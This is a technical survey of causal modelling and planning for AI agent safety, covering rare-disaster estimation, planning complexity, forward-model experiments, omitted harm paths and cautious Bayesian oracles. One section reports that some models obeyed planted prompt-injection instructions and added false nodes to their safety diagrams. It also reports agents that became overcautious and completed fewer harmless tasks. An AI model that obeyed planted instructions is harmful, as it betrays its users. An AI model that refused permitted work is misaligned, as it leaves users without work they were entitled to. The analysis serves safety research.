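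An agent's average error can be small even when it badly underestimates the probability of a rare disaster. Suppose a shared fault damages two transformers together with probability one in a million, and otherwise both are intact. If the agent puts them in separate clusters, it estimates the chance that both are damaged as one in a trillion, which is a million times too low. Yet the relative entropy is only 0.000015, far below the errors in the table.

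In *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, Poupart and Boutilier (2000) propose judging an approximation by how much utility the agent loses by acting on it. By that standard, whether the two transformers belong in one cluster depends partly on how bad it would be to lose both.

Particle filtering represents the belief state by a sample instead. The agent keeps, say, 10,000 complete simulated states, called particles. It draws each particle's next state from the model, weights each particle by how probable the new observation is in that state, and draws a new set of 10,000 in proportion to the weights. Because each particle is a complete state, the sample preserves the dependence between the transformers. But a one-in-a-million fault has a 99% chance of being in none of the 10,000 particles. In that case, the agent assigns the fault a probability of zero, and no alarm can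 raise that probability until a simulated transition produces the fault.

### Simulating rare disasters

Given a starting state, an agent can simulate any fixed plan by drawing each variable in turn from its table. A ten-day run of a model with 50 variables takes 500 draws, regardless of the network's treewidth. If an event has probability p, the standard error of its estimated probability after N runs is √(p(1 − p)/N). For the 25% risk of an overload, 1,875 runs reduce the standard error to one percentage point.

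For a rare disaster, the agent needs a bound on the relative error, because an estimate of zero is within 0.001 of a true probability of one in a million. With N runs and a disaster of probability p, the relative error (the standard error divided by p) is about 1/√(Np). A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 simulated disasters, which means about 100 million runs if the probability is one in a million. Those runs take about an hour and a half for each plan at ten million draws a second, or three years with a physics simulator that needs one second per run.

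Importance sampling can greatly reduce this number. The agent simulates from altered tables, Q, in which disasters are common. It gives each run that ends in disaster the weight P(history) / Q(history), where P is the original model, and gives every other run a weight of zero. It then averages the weights over all the runs.

Suppose a large blackout requires three independent protective devices to fail, each with probability 0.01. If the simulation raises each probability to 0.5, an average of one run in eight ends in a blackout, and each of those runs gets a weight of (0.01 / 0.5)³ = 0.000008. The expected estimate of the blackout probability is then one in a million, which is correct, and about 700 runs give a relative error of 10%.

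This works only if someone knows how the disaster can happen. Suppose a software fault can also cause the blackout, with probability two in a million, and the designer has left the table for that fault unaltered. The 700 runs will almost certainly contain no such fault. The agent will then estimate the probability of a blackout as one in a million instead of three in a million, and it won't be able to detect the error from its results.

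Altering many variables at once gives a few runs very large weights and most runs tiny ones. If the simulation doubles the chance of heat from 0.3 to 0.6 on each of 30 days, about 14,000 runs give as much information about a rare event unrelated to heat as one ordinary run. Unless Dagum and Luby's NP-hard problem has a fast solution, no method for choosing the altered tables can work quickly in every network.

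### Searching for the best plan

An agent that chooses one of ten actions on each of ten days has 10^10 possible plans. At a millisecond each, checking them all takes almost four months. Stenseke considers an agent that can take each of n actions at most once and can look up the value of any plan in a single step. The agent has 2^n − 1 sets of actions to compare, which is 15 for four actions and 1,023 for ten. If the order matters, four actions allow 64 plans and ten allow about 9.9 million.

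There are far more plans that respond to observations than fixed sequences of actions. If the agent acts once a day and makes one yes-or-no observation after each action, a ten-day plan has to specify an action for each of 1,023 situations. With ten actions to choose from, there are 10^1023 such plans.

An agent doesn't always have to compare plans one by one. If it can see the whole state and list every possible state in a table, it can work backwards from the last day, finding the best action in each state. For equipment with two states and ten available actions, planning ten days this way takes about 400 multiplications. But 50 yes-or-no variables have about 10^15 states, which is too many to list, and an agent that sees only part of the state has to choose an action for each belief state it might reach.

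Stenseke reports results for several versions of the problem. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. EXPSPACE allows the memory to grow exponentially.

| How the problem describes states | What the agent sees | How far ahead it plans | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A table of all states | Everything | A fixed number of steps | Fast |
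| Variables, with actions whose results are certain | Everything | Until it reaches a goal | PSPACE-complete |
| A table of all states | Part of the state | No more steps than there are states | PSPACE-complete |
| Variables | Part of the state | Up to exponentially many steps | EXPSPACE-complete |
| A table of all states | Part of the state | Forever | Undecidable |

In the last case, the question is whether any policy achieves more than a given value. This is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly for every such problem, however long it runs. Omid Madani and colleagues proved this, including for problems in which the aim is to avoid certain states, such as a large blackout.

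The result doesn't apply to an agent with a fixed deadline. An agent that discounts the future can also get as close to the best value as it likes by planning far enough ahead. At a discount of 1% a day, everything after day 1,000 accounts for less than a 20,000th of the greatest possible total. But such an agent gives almost no weight to harm after day 1,000.

### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

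Stenseke concludes from results like these that "perfect moral machines are impossible". A perfect machine would always do what its ethical theory rates best. For a machine that judges actions by their consequences, he cites three obstacles: the number of plans, the difficulty of causal inference and the need to act on partial information. He finds similar obstacles for machines that follow rules or learn virtues from examples.

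The conclusion follows if a perfect machine has to find the best action in every case within a reasonable time. For problems with a fixed deadline, the results show only that a machine would be too slow in some cases. This is proven for the EXPSPACE-complete problem in the table, but for the NP-hard and PSPACE-complete problems it depends on unproven assumptions. Stenseke writes that PSPACE-hard problems would remain intractable even if every problem in NP had a fast solution, but nobody has proved this.

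The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* notes that the hardness results describe the worst case, and that networks often have structure an algorithm can exploit, as the traffic and water models did. Stenseke accepts that low treewidth can make inference tractable, but objects that real systems are not guaranteed to have it. A designer who removes arrows to make a model faster may omit real causes.

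This danger is serious when predicting widespread harm, which often comes from links between parts that normally work separately. But the designer can sometimes have both speed and accuracy. Adding a single cause shared by 1,000 towns raises the treewidth by at most 1, so leaving it out saves little computation. The computation becomes impractical when many shared causes each affect a different, overlapping set of towns.

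Another reply is that an agent can settle for a good enough answer. This is reasonable for benefits, since a plan with 1% less benefit than the best one is usually fine. It is less convincing for disasters, because an error of one percentage point in the probability of a large blackout could change which plan the agent should choose.

Some planning problems are also hard to approximate. Stenseke describes a kindergarten where a few babysitters divide their attention among many children, whose behaviour keeps changing while nobody is watching. In the general problem, even deciding whether the best policy earns any reward is PSPACE-hard. A fast method that guaranteed even a small fraction of the best possible reward would answer that question.

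Checking a risk against a threshold is easier than estimating it, as long as the agent allows a margin. Suppose the agent must reject plans with at least a 0.1% chance of a large blackout, must accept those with at most a 0.01% chance, and may decide either way in between. It simulates each plan 10,000 times and rejects any plan that produces five or more large blackouts. It will wrongly accept a plan with a 0.1% risk about 3% of the time, and wrongly reject one with a 0.01% risk about 0.4% of the time. If both limits were a thousand times lower, it would need ten million runs per plan for the same error rates.

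Plain simulation isn't enough when the agent has to condition on an improbable observation, because few runs will match it. Chakraborty and colleagues show that a gap between the two thresholds also helps with harder inference problems, if the program can use a solver for NP problems. These solvers often work well in practice but can be slow in the worst case.

Screening a few candidate plans also takes much less computation than finding the best one. With 10,000 ten-day runs per plan, testing 20 plans takes about ten seconds at the earlier speed of ten million draws a second, whereas testing all 10^10 would take about 160 years. Stenseke reports that, in work by Lindner and colleagues, the computation needed to check whether a given plan is morally permissible also depends on the moral principle used. Checking a plan against rules about which acts are allowed takes time proportional to the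 size of the problem. Checking it against principles of harm avoidance is co-NP-complete, so a plan that fails has a short proof of failure, but there may be no quick way to show that a plan passes. Checking it by utilitarian standards is PSPACE-complete.

Simulating a plan takes little computation only if the plan specifies what to do in each situation. If the plan is "take the line out today and then do whatever is best", every simulated day contains its own planning problem.

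Screening many plans also lets some dangerous ones through by luck. If an agent tests 1,000 plans that each have a 0.1% chance of causing a large blackout, about 29 will pass. If dangerous plans tend to be more profitable than safe ones, an agent that picks the most profitable passing plan will probably pick one of those 29. Retesting all the passing plans with fresh simulations would leave about one dangerous plan, and a third test would almost certainly remove it.

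## Experiments with agents that simulate outcomes before acting

Repeated simulation can catch a dangerous plan that passed by luck, but not one that passed because the model was wrong. An experimenter can measure how often a wrong model lets a dangerous plan through by letting a planner that uses a learned model act on a system whose true mechanisms are known. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026), a single-author preprint from the Indian company ThinkingDBx, does this. Its motivating example is a program that changes a database exactly as its user asked but also removes a constraint that other services depend on, causing damage that appears one or two steps later.

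### A planner that screens its actions

The planner chooses among six candidate actions. It simulates each one for three steps using a forward model, which predicts the next state from the present state and an action. The simulated agent takes the candidate action in the first step and does nothing in the other two. The planner discards every candidate whose predicted path crosses a safety limit and takes the most useful of the rest. If none remain, it defers instead of acting.

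Madapathi generated seven random systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20. Each is a dynamic causal Bayesian network in which every arrow runs from one time step to the next. The planner sees all the variables, with some measurement error. The forward models learned from 10,000 steps of history. In about half of those steps, Madapathi set one randomly chosen variable to a random value.

The safety variable was the one with the most ancestors, so actions usually caused harm indirectly. Its limit was low enough that about 30% of random actions would exceed it. Each system had 300 test episodes, and in a quarter of them no candidate action was safe.

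Madapathi compared four kinds of forward model. The causal model has a separate small neural network for each variable, and a learned graph determines each network's inputs. An action replaces the mechanism of any variable it sets. The other three models have no causal graph and treat the action as one more input. They are a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses the state before predicting; a recurrent network in the style of the Dreamer system; and a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models.

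These three also ran with a "do-wrapper", which takes the model's prediction for no action, overwrites the variables that the action sets, and continues the simulation from there. This handles the action correctly for any model, so the remaining differences come from what each model learned about the system.

Two reference planners define the scale. The oracle simulates each action with the true mechanisms, and the no-model planner assumes that actions change nothing.

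excess violations = (planner's rate − oracle's rate) / (no-model rate − oracle's rate)

A score of 0 therefore means a planner is as safe as the oracle, and 1 means it is no safer than one that ignores the effects of its actions. In one 10-variable system, the oracle crossed the limit in 3.7% of episodes, the no-model planner in 37.7% and the causal model in 7.6%, which gives the causal model a score of 0.11. The oracle sometimes crosses the limit because it starts from a noisy measurement and can't predict random disturbances.

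| Forward model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal, learned graph | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| VAE with do-wrapper | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Dreamer-style with do-wrapper | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Transformer with do-wrapper | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Causal, true graph supplied | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

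The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise, since the causal model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. With 20 variables the observed gap is wider, 0.41 against 0.53, but it comes from only two systems, and the average paired difference of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.12.

The evidence for the causal model is stronger for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. With 10 variables, the causal model scored 0.18, compared with 0.28 for the best baseline, and was safer than each baseline in at least 13 of 15 paired comparisons. Theory predicts an advantage here because a model with separate mechanisms can combine what it learned from actions on single variables.

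The causal model also predicted three-step outcomes more accurately in all 396 paired comparisons. Its choices improved much less than its predictions, presumably because most prediction errors don't change whether a candidate is predicted to cross the safety limit. Averaged over the 10-variable systems, it crossed the limit in 14.0% of episodes with single-variable actions, compared with 15.1% for the VAE with the wrapper and 8.6% for the oracle.

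### What helped and what did not

In another version of the causal model, the graph connected latent variables, which a network computes from the observations. Without the do-wrapper, this version scored 0.68 on 10 variables, worse than all three unstructured models (0.33 to 0.49). It simulated setting observed variable 3 by setting latent variable 3, but nothing in training made the two correspond. On the grid, this would be like ordering the line out of service and having the simulation change some mixture of line, weather and demand. The do-wrapper improved this version's score to 0.34.

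The explicit do-operator, by contrast, made little difference once the model had the right variables. When Madapathi removed it and let each network learn what happens to a variable when someone sets it, the score went from 0.25 to 0.26. The training data contained thousands of such actions, so the networks could learn this from examples.

Those actions were also chosen at random, so nothing hidden influenced both an action and its result. The experiment therefore doesn't test the advantage a causal model had on the grid operators' records, where maintenance depended on the weather.

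Removing the penalty that prunes unnecessary arrows worsened the score (lower is better) from 0.25 to 0.30 with 10 variables, and from 0.40 to 0.53 for two-variable actions with 20 variables. With only 500 steps of training data, the penalty had not yet removed any arrows, but the causal model still scored 0.29 on two-variable actions, against 0.48 for the best baseline without the wrapper. With that little data, its advantage came from having a separate mechanism for each variable and handling actions correctly.

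A latent model that kept every possible arrow had the lowest score for single-variable actions on 10 variables, 0.20. Its extra training data, which only a simulator can produce, showed what a different action would have done under the same random disturbances. Madapathi didn't test this version on 20 variables.

Agents given the true graph still scored 0.24 and 0.34, so most of the gap to the oracle did not come from missing or false arrows. The networks had to learn the strength of each causal effect from noisy measurements, and small errors add up over three steps. The planner also relies on a single prediction for each candidate action, so it treats an action as safe even when the predicted outcome is just inside the limit. Madapathi suggests adding uncertainty estimates and safety margins.

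### The withdrawn claim

An earlier version of the study reported that the causal model violated the safety limit in 0.5% of cases and a Transformer in 18%, a 36-fold difference. Madapathi reran the experiments, found two faults and withdrew the claim.

The causal model learned a graph with no arrows, missing all eight in the true graph. The paper reported the resulting distance of 8 between the two graphs as a sign of accuracy. Each possible arrow started exactly at the threshold for being counted, and two penalties in the training pushed it below that threshold. One penalty was meant to prevent cycles, which can't occur when every arrow points to the next time step.

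The test didn't expose this because every candidate action set either the safety variable or the goal variable directly. A model could pass by predicting that a variable set to 2 takes the value 2, even if it captured no indirect effects. The unsafe values, from 1.6 to 2.5, also lay outside the training range, which ended at 1.5. When Madapathi moved the unsafe values inside the training range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%, and the model with the empty graph had no violations.

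Anyone testing an agent's foresight could guard against this by also testing a model that ignores the state of the system. If that model passes, the test doesn't measure foresight.

### Drawing a diagram before acting

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model draws an influence diagram of its task before it acts. The model adds nodes for circumstances, decisions and results, and labels each result as relating to helpfulness or safety. Software checks the diagram for cycles and disconnected parts. The agent then receives a text version, with instructions to find its place in the diagram and consider what harm could follow. After each action, the model can revise the diagram.

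The text version lists names and descriptions but no probabilities, so the agent can't use it to calculate P(harm | do(action)). It works more like a structured reminder. In one test, a user asked the agent to share the latest message on a phone, and the message contained a verification code. An agent with an ordinary safety prompt noted that the message was sensitive but shared it anyway. An agent with a "privacy violation" node in its diagram asked for consent first.

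The table gives refusal rates for GPT-4o on three benchmarks of risky tasks.

| Benchmark | Safety prompt | Diagram, revised at each step | Diagram, never revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileSafetyBench (35 risky phone tasks) | about 26% | 80.0% | 37.1% |
| RedCode-Exec (4,050 cases of harmful code) | 30.8% | 46.9% | 46.4% |
| AgentHarm (176 harmful requests) | about 74% | 86.9% | 85.2% |

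Revision matters most on the phone benchmark, where risks often emerge during the task. In one case, the user tells the agent to follow Brian's suggestion in a text message, and the conversation turns out to be about planning a theft. In the other two benchmarks, the danger is usually visible from the start. Revision made each action 2.7 times as expensive on the phone benchmark and about twice as expensive on the others. Using a smaller model to draw the diagrams halved the cost on RedCode-Exec without making the agent less safe.

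It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the diagram. When the model revises the diagram, it is also instructed to describe every sign of risk in what it has just observed. The ablation removes both this search for risks and the revisions, so it can't separate their effects.

A higher refusal rate can also mean that an agent has become more cautious in general. On harmless phone tasks, the completion rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were up to 14 percentage points lower than with the other prompts, mainly because the agents asked for consent before reading messages. Many attacks still worked. In RedCode-Exec, harmful code had its intended effect in 34% to 52% of cases, depending on the model.

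The diagram also helped some language models resist instructions that attackers had planted in messages or posts. GPT-4o resisted seven of ten such attacks, up from one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted all ten, up from seven. Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted one and Qwen2.5-72B three, the same as before. These two sometimes followed planted instructions to add false nodes to the diagram that was meant to expose the attack. All four models date from 2024, and current ones may have quite different refusal rates.

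### Language models as simulators

A language model can also predict the outcome of an action directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict what an environment will return after an agent acts. Its benchmark uses recorded runs of models such as Claude Opus 4.6 in seven domains, including command-line and desktop tasks.

*MLE-World* (2026) takes a similar approach to machine-learning experiments. Before a program runs, a language model predicts what it will print and estimates the probabilities that it will finish cleanly or crash with a particular error. If the prediction is uncertain, the agent has to run the program. This is a reasonable fallback for an experiment on a computer, but on a power grid, the purpose of the forecast is to avoid having to try the action.

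The training data for *MLE-World* include failed runs because a model trained only on successful runs would be least accurate on faulty programs, where the agent needs it most. A model of the grid trained only on uneventful days would have the same weakness.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested how well eleven language models predict the effects of interventions in Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, expand and fight. From a saved game, the experimenters changed one thing, such as a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to a neighbour, and let the game continue with and without the change. The models read reports of the game's history and predicted both futures. Their score for the size of the effects is

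capture = 1 − (sum of the errors in the predicted effects) / (sum of the sizes of the real effects)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of no change scores 0. On the grid, maintenance raises the overload risk by 17.6 percentage points. A forecast of 8.8 points would score 0.5, and a forecast of 40 points would score −0.27, even though it correctly predicts an increase.

| Forecaster | Size of effect (capture) | Direction of effect |
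| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.08 | 0.33 |
| GLM-5.3 | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.60 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.39 | 0.92 |

Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than guessing, which scores 0 on the direction scale. But in the standard setting, all eleven would have predicted the size of effects better by answering "no change" every time. The models also typically shifted their forecasts about as much for placebo changes, which should have had little or no effect, as for real ones. An agent that forecast this way would raise many false alarms. Scaling down all its forecasts wouldn't correct its errors, because they go in both directions.

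The manual contained the game's rules and regularities from 447 other games. Given the manual and some tools, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better with the same observations, so a large part of the problem was that the models didn't know the mechanisms. GPT-5.6 Sol also improved when it had to write a small simulator and run it 50 times instead of reasoning freely, though this comparison covered only 30 situations.

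Forecasts can be useful even when they are inaccurate. Li and colleagues had Qwen3.8-Flash-Next play the game with advice from each of four models, including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next itself, and compared its scores with those it got when it reviewed its own plans. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the player's score by 1.40 and 1.28 points, while advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66, even though Kimi K3 best predicted how the game would go without intervention. In one game, Claude Opus 5 noticed that the player had mistaken a conditional probability of losing a city for a certainty. It redirected the remaining gold to one fortified defender, which saved two cities.

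### Formal causal questions

Other tests describe a causal model in words and ask a yes-or-no question about it. The best known is CLadder, which Jin and colleagues published in 2023. Its questions cover observations, interventions and counterfactuals, and software calculates the correct answers. *CRAwDAD* (2025) cites GPT-4's early results of 70.4% accuracy overall and 62.1% on counterfactuals. People often use these results as evidence that language models reason poorly about causes.

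Newer models have beaten those scores. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated new CLadder questions and also used CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual questions. The last row of the table shows results for a simple statistical classifier they trained on superficial features of CLadder questions, such as their length and which of two probabilities is larger.

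| | CLadder | CounterBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 52.1% |
| Classifier using superficial features | 86.8% | 79.1% |

The classifier does well because the questions contain shortcuts. Many that ask whether an intervention raises a probability can be answered by comparing the first two numbers in the text. In the grid records, the overload risk is 14% with the line out and 9.8% with it in. Comparing these numbers gives the correct answer that taking the line out raises the risk, but the real effect is more than four times as large as this comparison suggests. In the records of maintenance orders, comparing 11.8% with 12.0% wrongly suggests that orders reduce the risk, when they more than double it.

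Clarke and colleagues think that the language models probably learned such shortcuts from copies of CLadder in their training data. Removing the causal graph and the background from the questions lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed numbers needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but got it wrong almost every time after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

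A more charitable explanation for some of this is that a model can often predict the direction of an effect from the subject of the question, without the numbers, as a sensible person would. That doesn't explain the failure with "hard-working".

The CounterBench results are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning, can probably do better than chance on questions that require only following stated rules. The low scores may partly reflect the prompt, which required a one-word answer. In the original *CounterBench* (2025) experiments, GPT-4o reached 75.8% with a prompt that guided it through the steps. Most of the other original scores were near chance, but they are for models from 2024 or earlier and are too old to indicate what current models can do.

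CLadder does not test most of an agent's task. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that each question supplies the causal graph and all the data needed, so the test measures whether a model can carry out a calculation. An operator given the grid's graph and tables could do the same kind of calculation with a pocket calculator.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked language models open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The answers often skipped steps or went back to describing the world as it is. But another language model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers. Half of the score depends on whether the answer's text supports each causal link it contains, not on whether the link is real, so a coherent but false answer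 could score well.

### From test systems to real ones

All the tests that measure predictions against true effects depend on a simulator that can run the same situation twice, which no real system allows. There is some evidence that the results carry over to the real world. Across groups of four to six models, overall scores on *CivWorldBench* correlated at 0.79 to 0.95 with scores for forecasting real events. However, those forecasts were mostly about what would happen rather than what an action would change, and the same models did badly at predicting the effects of actions in the game.

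Madapathi's systems also suited the causal model. They had the form it assumes, with delayed effects and additive noise. The agent observed every variable and knew which ones each action would set. Madapathi lists hidden variables, effects within a time step and actions with unknown targets as untested. Any of these could reduce or reverse the causal model's advantage, as the latent version showed for one case.

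Unsafe actions were common in these systems, but the worst accidents on a real grid are rare. Even after 300 episodes without a violation, the true rate could still be 1%, ten times the 0.1% cap on large blackouts used earlier. Showing with 95% confidence that a planner meets that cap would take about 3,000 episodes without a large blackout, and the simulator would have to include every important way one can happen.

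## Harms that the model leaves out

A designer who uses a causal model as a safeguard has the agent compute P(harm | do(action)) before every action and refuse any action that scores too high. If the tables are accurate and the computation finishes in time, the agent will refuse every seriously harmful action on four conditions:

1. The harm has a variable in the model.
2. Every important path from the action to the harm is in the graph.
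3. The mechanisms along those paths still hold under the new action.
4. The forecast reaches far enough ahead.

Sound reasoning from a causal graph can still miss a harm if the graph has no variable for it, and a graph with a missing variable can look as complete as one without. In the late 1920s, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues looked for a refrigerant that was neither poisonous nor flammable, and settled on chlorofluorocarbons. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. A causal model from 1930 would have correctly predicted few poisonings and few fires. But it would have had no variable for ozone and no path from refrigerators to the stratosphere, and its builders would have had no reason to extend it decades ahead.

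A broad harm variable, such as deaths from any cause, removes the need to list every kind of harm in advance. But the modeller still has to find the causal paths that lead to it. The 1930 model could have included deaths and still left out the path from refrigerants through ozone loss and skin cancer to deaths.

An action can also change the mechanisms themselves. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help from its test driver. The car may still become less safe if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive. A model that treats their behaviour as fixed would miss this change, however many test miles it learned from.

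### An omitted path on the grid

Suppose the hospital's main feeder cable is tested on 20% of days, whatever the weather. On those days the hospital gets its power from the line that the program plans to take out for maintenance. The operators have always phoned the hospital first and left the line in service during tests. Nobody recorded the calls, and the model has no variable for the tests.

In the model, maintenance can cut off the hospital only by causing an overload, and an overload cuts it off 10% of the time. In reality, taking the line out on a test day always cuts off the hospital. An order that ignores the weather therefore has a true risk of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 22%.

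| Order | Hospital loses power, model | Hospital loses power, reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line out, mild day | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Line out, hot day | 6.0% | 24.8% |
| Line out, any weather | 2.5% | 22.0% |
| Line in, any weather | 0.7% | 0.7% |

If the program must refuse any order with more than a 5% risk to the hospital, it will still approve this order. It will even prefer this order to one whose risk is correctly estimated at 4%.

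More records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the model fits them perfectly as long as the line is never out on a test day. The operators' caution kept the hospital safe, but it also kept evidence of the danger out of the records. Ten days of maintenance at random times would probably reveal the path, but only because that maintenance would have a 92% chance of cutting off the hospital at least once.

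An omitted path can also make a safe action look dangerous, for example if the hospital has a backup generator that the model leaves out. The false alarm does some harm, but somebody is likely to investigate it, whereas people have no obvious reason to investigate an action that looks safe in the model.

### Discovering what is missing

Some models allow for things the modeller hasn't listed. BLOG, a modelling language that Brian Milch and colleagues introduced in 2005, lets a model leave the number of objects unspecified. A radar model written in it can infer that a third aircraft exists from signals that two aircraft can't explain, but the modeller still has to specify aircraft as a possible type of object. A grid model could infer an extra faulty transformer in the same way, but it couldn't infer a feeder test unless the modeller had included feeder tests as a possibility.

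Another approach gives the model an unlimited supply of hidden states. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, object that such states have no meaning that an agent could explain to a user or ask an expert about. The approach also doesn't cover cases where the agent discovers a new action.

Their own agent starts with a few named variables and actions and adds others during learning. It has a dynamic Bayesian network for each action and learns from an expert who knows the true problem. Three kinds of event can reveal that something is missing:

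- After the agent has performed badly for a while, the expert recommends a better action, which may be new to it.
- The expert recommends one action on one occasion and a different one on another, although the two situations look identical to the agent. The agent then asks which variable differed.
- The agent receives different rewards in states that look the same in every respect it thinks matters. It then asks what else affects the reward.

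The agent can't recover the past values of a new variable, so it discards its old counts and carries its conclusions over as starting beliefs. For each set of parents it had considered, it keeps 90% of the probability on that set and moves 10% to the same set plus the new variable.

In one test, a robot that had to fetch coffee began with one of four actions and one of six variables, and learned near-optimal behaviour. In a factory problem with 14 variables and 14 actions, the agent also succeeded, and it learned faster than an agent that started again after each discovery.

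But the agent's loss is only guaranteed to eventually fall within the expert's tolerance. With a tolerant expert, the coffee robot never learned that it could pick up an umbrella, because its policy was already good enough that the expert had no reason to advise it. An agent can fail to learn about a rare disaster in the same way, because it may perform well for years before one occurs.

The unexpected-reward signal has a similar weakness. On the grid, it would appear only after the hospital had lost power, and only if the program's reward depended on the hospital. Innes and Lascarides also assume that the state completely determines the reward. In a system with random outcomes, two different results from the same apparent state don't prove that a variable is missing.

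An agent may also learn little by experimenting on its own. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a barley farmer whose crops come out deformed. A neighbour explains that the cause is a fungus that spreads in hot weather, and that fungicide would prevent it. The farmer would have been unlikely to arrive at either idea just by planting more barley. Even a helpful expert may leave something out, because the expert introduces at most one new concept at a time to keep learning manageable. When the agent asks what it cares about besides yield and protein, the expert might answer "bad publicity" without mentioning fungus outbreaks, which also matter.

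Both versions assume an infallible expert who already knows every relevant variable, so they cover harms that are unknown to the agent but known to somebody. The agent could have learned about the feeder tests with a phone call, for example, but nobody knew about ozone depletion in 1930. For harms that nobody knows about, an agent has to rely on events its model didn't predict, preferably ones that do little damage. If the hospital's backup batteries switch on more often than the model predicts, the program can look for a missing cause before anyone loses power.

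### How search exploits errors

An agent that compares many plans is especially likely to choose one that the model is wrong about. Suppose every plan has the same true risk, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors. The plan with the lowest predicted risk is then the one whose error lowers its prediction the most. The table shows the average result if every plan has a true risk of 5% and the errors have a standard deviation of one percentage point.

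| Candidates | Underestimate, in standard deviations | Predicted risk of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.1% |

When an agent picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk from many, it tends to pick one whose risk the model underestimates. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Given 1,000 risky plans, a 2% cap on estimated risk would stop nearly every one if the agent proposed it alone, but the plan with the lowest estimate will usually pass. Better search makes this worse, even though the model's average accuracy hasn't changed.

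Fresh simulations won't remove errors that come from the model itself, but a statistical correction can help when the designer knows roughly how large those errors are. Suppose the plans' true risks vary around 10% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and prediction errors have a standard deviation of two. Among 100 plans, the lowest predicted risk will be about 4.4%. The correct estimate of that plan's risk is 8.9%, which keeps only a fifth of the prediction's distance from the average because 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2.

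That correction assumes that errors are spread evenly among the plans, but an omitted path causes no error for most plans and a very large one for a few. On the grid, the error is 19.5 percentage points for every plan that takes the line out regardless of the weather. No correction based on typical errors would account for this, and the search will find those plans because they look safe. If experienced operators have never used a plan that looks both safe and profitable, they may know something that the model leaves out.

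Another remedy is to search less hard for the best plan. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes choosing at random from, say, the top-scoring tenth of the plans that people would ordinarily propose. If one ordinary plan in 1,000 conceals a disaster, at most one in 100 of the top tenth does. An agent that always takes the top-scoring plan has no such limit, since that plan could be the disastrous one every time. Choosing at random gives up some benefit, and the limit is useful only if ordinary plans are fairly safe.

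A designer can also require a second, separately built model to approve the plan. A dangerous plan is then approved only if both models fail to predict the harm. But if both learned from the same operators' records, neither will contain the feeder tests.

### Caution across many models

The main reply to these problems is that an agent can keep many theories of how the world works, rather than trust one model, and refuse an action if any plausible theory predicts serious harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this idea as a theorem.

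The agent gives each theory a starting probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Suppose that on the grid it gives 99% to the theory without feeder tests and 1% to the theory with them. Both fit the operators' records equally well, so these probabilities never change. The average predicted risk to the hospital is 0.99 × 2.5% + 0.01 × 22% = 2.7%, which is within the 5% cap even though the theory with feeder tests is the correct one.

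Under the cautious rule, the agent ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. The agent then uses the highest risk that any of the kept theories predicts. With α = 0.005, it keeps both grid theories, gets a risk of 22% and refuses the order.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this highest prediction is never below the true risk at any step, provided that

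α < δ × the starting probability of the true theory

The true theory is likely to stay in the set because evidence rarely counts strongly against it. When the true theory generates the data, one divided by its current probability does not rise on average. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, its probability never falls below δ times its starting value. A theory above that level always stays in the set, because the combined probability it is compared with can't exceed 1. For 90% confidence on the grid, α must be below 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

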